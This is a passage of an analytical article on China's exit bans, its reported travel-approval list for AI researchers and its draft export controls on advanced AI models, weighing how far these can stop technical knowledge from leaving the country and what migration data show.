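Chinese law allowed exit bans before this order, as the Manus case shows. In CISTEC's view, the order gives a clear legal basis for bans in similar cases. CISTEC adds that foreigners could also face exit bans for export-control violations under the older exit and entry law, which lets officials stop foreign criminal suspects and defendants from leaving.

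The number of possible violations may soon grow. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft covers the weights, source code, architecture designs and training techniques of advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would count as advanced if it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

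China announced these export bans in October as a draft open to a month of public comment, though Hindustan Times describes them as laws that China has passed. One part took effect immediately, requiring exporters to register in advance any transfers of the technologies covered by the draft, including transfers already under way. If officials treat failure to register as a violation, Article 4 could already apply to it.

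Registration also covers a sale that gives a foreign company control of Chinese technology, and ChinaTalk points out that moving its legal home abroad, as Manus did, would not exempt a company from the rules. Another regulation, State Council Order No. 837, governs Chinese investment overseas. The Han Kun lawyers recommend that a company planning to relocate a core team check both the investment rules and the export rules. A plan to send engineers to a foreign subsidiary might therefore conflict with these rules even if none of the engineers were under an exit ban.

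### How the approval list differs

Unlike Order No. 841, which restricts people who have broken a rule, the approval list reportedly restricts people because they are valuable. A listed researcher needs permission to travel even if she has never disclosed anything. The Han Kun lawyers say the order does not create a new exit-approval system, so the list must rest on some other legal authority or on informal pressure.

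The Next Web describes how employers might pressure leading engineers to hand over their passports because the engineers' work could give them access to state or commercial secrets. The request sometimes appears as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, so an engineer might not know whether to object to her employer or to the government.

RAND's ISL4 also includes travel approval, but the employer grants it, and an employee who dislikes the rule can resign. Resigning may not free a listed Chinese researcher from the controls, because officials assess the person as well as the job. The American rule on working at advanced Chinese chip factories restricts the work an engineer does but not her travel.

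The two Chinese measures may look the same to the traveller. Someone turned back at the border without an explanation could be under an Article 4 ban or could lack approval. Outsiders therefore can't use accounts of airport stops to judge how often officials use the new order.

### Beijing's case and its critics

China's immigration administration told the state-run Global Times that the order is meant to make lawful travel easier and will not affect ordinary tourism, family visits, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). ABC News reports that the country's internet regulator made a similar statement, saying the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity (*China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

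Global Times also quotes experts who accuse Western media of a double standard. They point out that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security or foreign policy. Australian authorities can ask for a passport to be refused or cancelled if they reasonably suspect its holder would endanger security.

This is a fair reply to the claim that Article 4 restricts technology workers in general. The American and Australian rules also let officials act on what they expect someone to do, and unlike Article 4, neither seems to require an earlier violation. But the comparison doesn't justify the approval list. Both foreign rules concern conduct that officials think will be harmful, while the list reportedly includes people because of their importance.

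The commerce ministry also defends its draft export controls on safety grounds. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that hostile groups could use technology that writes and modifies malicious code to attack infrastructure or defence systems. This risk is a good reason to control methods that make such attacks easier, but a much weaker reason to restrict someone who knows how to train an ordinary model more cheaply.

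Critics argue that the controls will drive away the people China wants to keep. Bloomberg warned in May that they could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and retain staff. Hindustan Times quotes a recent arrival in Singapore who says of China, "It's suffocating there." For most citizens, the text of Order No. 841 doesn't support foreign newspapers' description of it as a sweeping tightening of travel. But its vague wording and the exception to the notice requirement give AI staff more reason to worry than the official assurances suggest.

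Trivium, a consultancy quoted by ABC News, saw the order as another sign that Beijing is serious about keeping technical knowledge in the country. This is compatible with the official account, because the government can intend to keep its chip designers without restricting tourists.

### Taiwan's rule

The Taiwanese government's Mainland Affairs Council warned that the order could put Taiwanese business people and chip staff at greater risk of exit restrictions on the mainland. Beijing's spokesperson replied that they had no need to worry.

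Taiwan requires people who work on core technology with government funding to get approval before they visit mainland China. This rule is narrower than the Chinese approval list. It depends on the kind of work and who funds it, so an engineer can find out in advance whether it applies to her, whereas a Chinese researcher may not know she is on the list until an official tells her. It also covers only travel to mainland China, so the engineer can attend a conference in Japan without approval.

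Taiwan's narrower rule is easier to get around. A mainland company that wanted to question a Taiwanese engineer could meet her in Singapore or call her at home. China's list makes meetings abroad harder to arrange, but it doesn't prevent phone calls.

### What a travel ban can stop

A travel ban can stop two of the main ways knowledge leaves a country, emigration and meetings abroad, but several others remain open.

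| Route | Can officials block it by refusing permission to travel? |
| --- | --- |
| Taking a job in another country | Yes, if the person hasn't already left |
| Meeting a recruiter or rival abroad | Yes |
| Explaining a method on a video call | No |
| Talking to a foreign visitor in China | No |
| Working from China for a foreign company | No |
| Publishing a paper or releasing model weights | No |

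Export rules may forbid some of the remaining routes, but officials would seldom notice a violation that took place in conversation. Even if they did, an exit ban under Article 4 would come too late to stop the disclosure.

A travel ban still makes it somewhat riskier for a researcher to leak secrets in conversation. On a foreign trip, she can talk for hours where Chinese authorities are unlikely to be listening, while at home or on a call she has more reason to fear that they are. The ban also makes it harder for foreign intelligence officers to approach her in person or put pressure on her. These effects should reduce deliberate leaks more than careless ones, since someone who doesn't realise that a remark is sensitive won't worry about who hears it.

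Travel bans should work better for tacit skill than for insights, but a foreign company can sometimes use a researcher's skill without bringing her abroad. Hindustan Times describes a company in Singapore that develops software for reading text in images and has contractors in Chengdu, in south-western China, do most of the engineering. This arrangement can work for ordinary AI products, but a company at the frontier would have more trouble with it if it wanted to keep its own methods away from China.

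Chinese companies also publish much of what their researchers know. Many release open models, whose structure anyone can examine, but ChinaTalk points out that the training data, the steps for preparing it and the training code usually remain private. The most valuable secrets may be in how a company trained its model, so it makes some sense for China to restrict a researcher's travel even when her employer releases the model she helped build.

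China's draft export rules would exempt technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development. The draft also excludes online access, so foreign customers could keep sending questions to Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model overseas would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own equipment there could qualify for an automatic licence. These rules concern weights, code and designs, which officials can describe in a licence, and give much less guidance on what a researcher may say.

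### Leaving earlier and staying away

A ban can also increase emigration among people it doesn't yet cover. Bloomberg noted that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Suppose a laboratory has 20 senior researchers on the approval list and 200 younger ones who are not. Without the list, two senior researchers and four younger ones would emigrate in a year. The list keeps both senior researchers in the country, but four more of the younger ones leave because they expect to be added to it.

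These numbers are invented, and whether the exchange is a bad one depends on what each person knows. The senior researchers probably know more secrets today, so the list may protect this year's methods quite well. The younger four might have become senior researchers in ten years. A government could reasonably accept the exchange if it cares mainly about insights that soon go out of date, but the exchange makes less sense if the government wants to build up skill.

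The travel controls give people who are already abroad a reason not to return. The Manus founders were based in Singapore, and officials could stop them from leaving China only because they had gone to Beijing. Another founder might decline an invitation to go there. Because the controls also extend to relatives, people have a further reason to move the whole family abroad before anyone is on the list, or to start their careers elsewhere.

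Hindustan Times spoke to several recent arrivals in Singapore who cited the family restrictions as a reason for not going back. This is evidence that the rules matter to some people, but journalists in Singapore are bound to meet those who left rather than those who stayed. The article also gives strong commercial reasons for leaving. Managers at one company thought it would be worth ten to fifteen times as much in America as in China, and Chinese AI firms face a price war at home. Many founders might have moved even without the travel rules.

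### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The best-known data on AI researchers' migration come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, used an earlier sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 worked at US institutions and had taken their first degrees in China, which the study used as a rough sign of where they came from. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, and ten had left to work in China.

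With a sample of 100, a finding of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%. The finding also describes people who left China years ago, so Chinese officials can't stop them from travelling unless they return. The study can show how well America keeps Chinese researchers, but it can't show how well China keeps them.

An analysis by the research group MacroPolo, reported by MIT Technology Review (2024), found that 90% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work, compared with 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States and stayed there. These figures predate all the recent restrictions. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 researchers trained in China would leave without a ban, so even a perfect ban would keep only about 100 more. Those 100 might include some of the best researchers, since foreign employers compete hardest for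 the best.

In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* puts the rate for more recent graduates at about 83% as of 2023. A rise in the number of researchers returning to China after 2025 could therefore continue an older trend, although these rates cover all of science and engineering, and AI may differ.

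A newer study by Carnegie China tracked 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS. Hindustan Times reports that Singapore was the fifth most common place for leading Chinese AI researchers to do postgraduate study, after China, America, South Korea and Britain. Many stay there to work. This makes Singapore an obvious place to look for people avoiding the travel rules, but it also means that the Chinese AI community there could be growing for reasons unrelated to the rules.

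None of these studies can yet show what effect the controls have had. Bloomberg reported the approval list only in May 2026 and its extension to families in September, and people often take a year or more to arrange a move abroad. Conference records also cover the list poorly, because it includes executives and founders who may never publish. If companies respond to the controls by publishing less, their researchers will disappear from the data even if they have not moved.

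The small number of people involved also makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. Suppose the list covers 300 people, of whom 2%, or six, would normally emigrate in a year. If only three left in the first year of the controls, the list might have halved emigration, but three or fewer would leave about 15% of the time even if the list had no effect.

A convincing study of the list's effect on emigration would compare people on the list with similar people just below the cut-off, before and after the list began. It would also count students who decided not to return and engineers who left before officials could list them. Only the Chinese government knows who is on the list, so outside researchers will probably have to compare whole companies or fields instead. Even a clear fall in emigration would not show that secrets had stopped leaking, because people can also share them on video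 calls.
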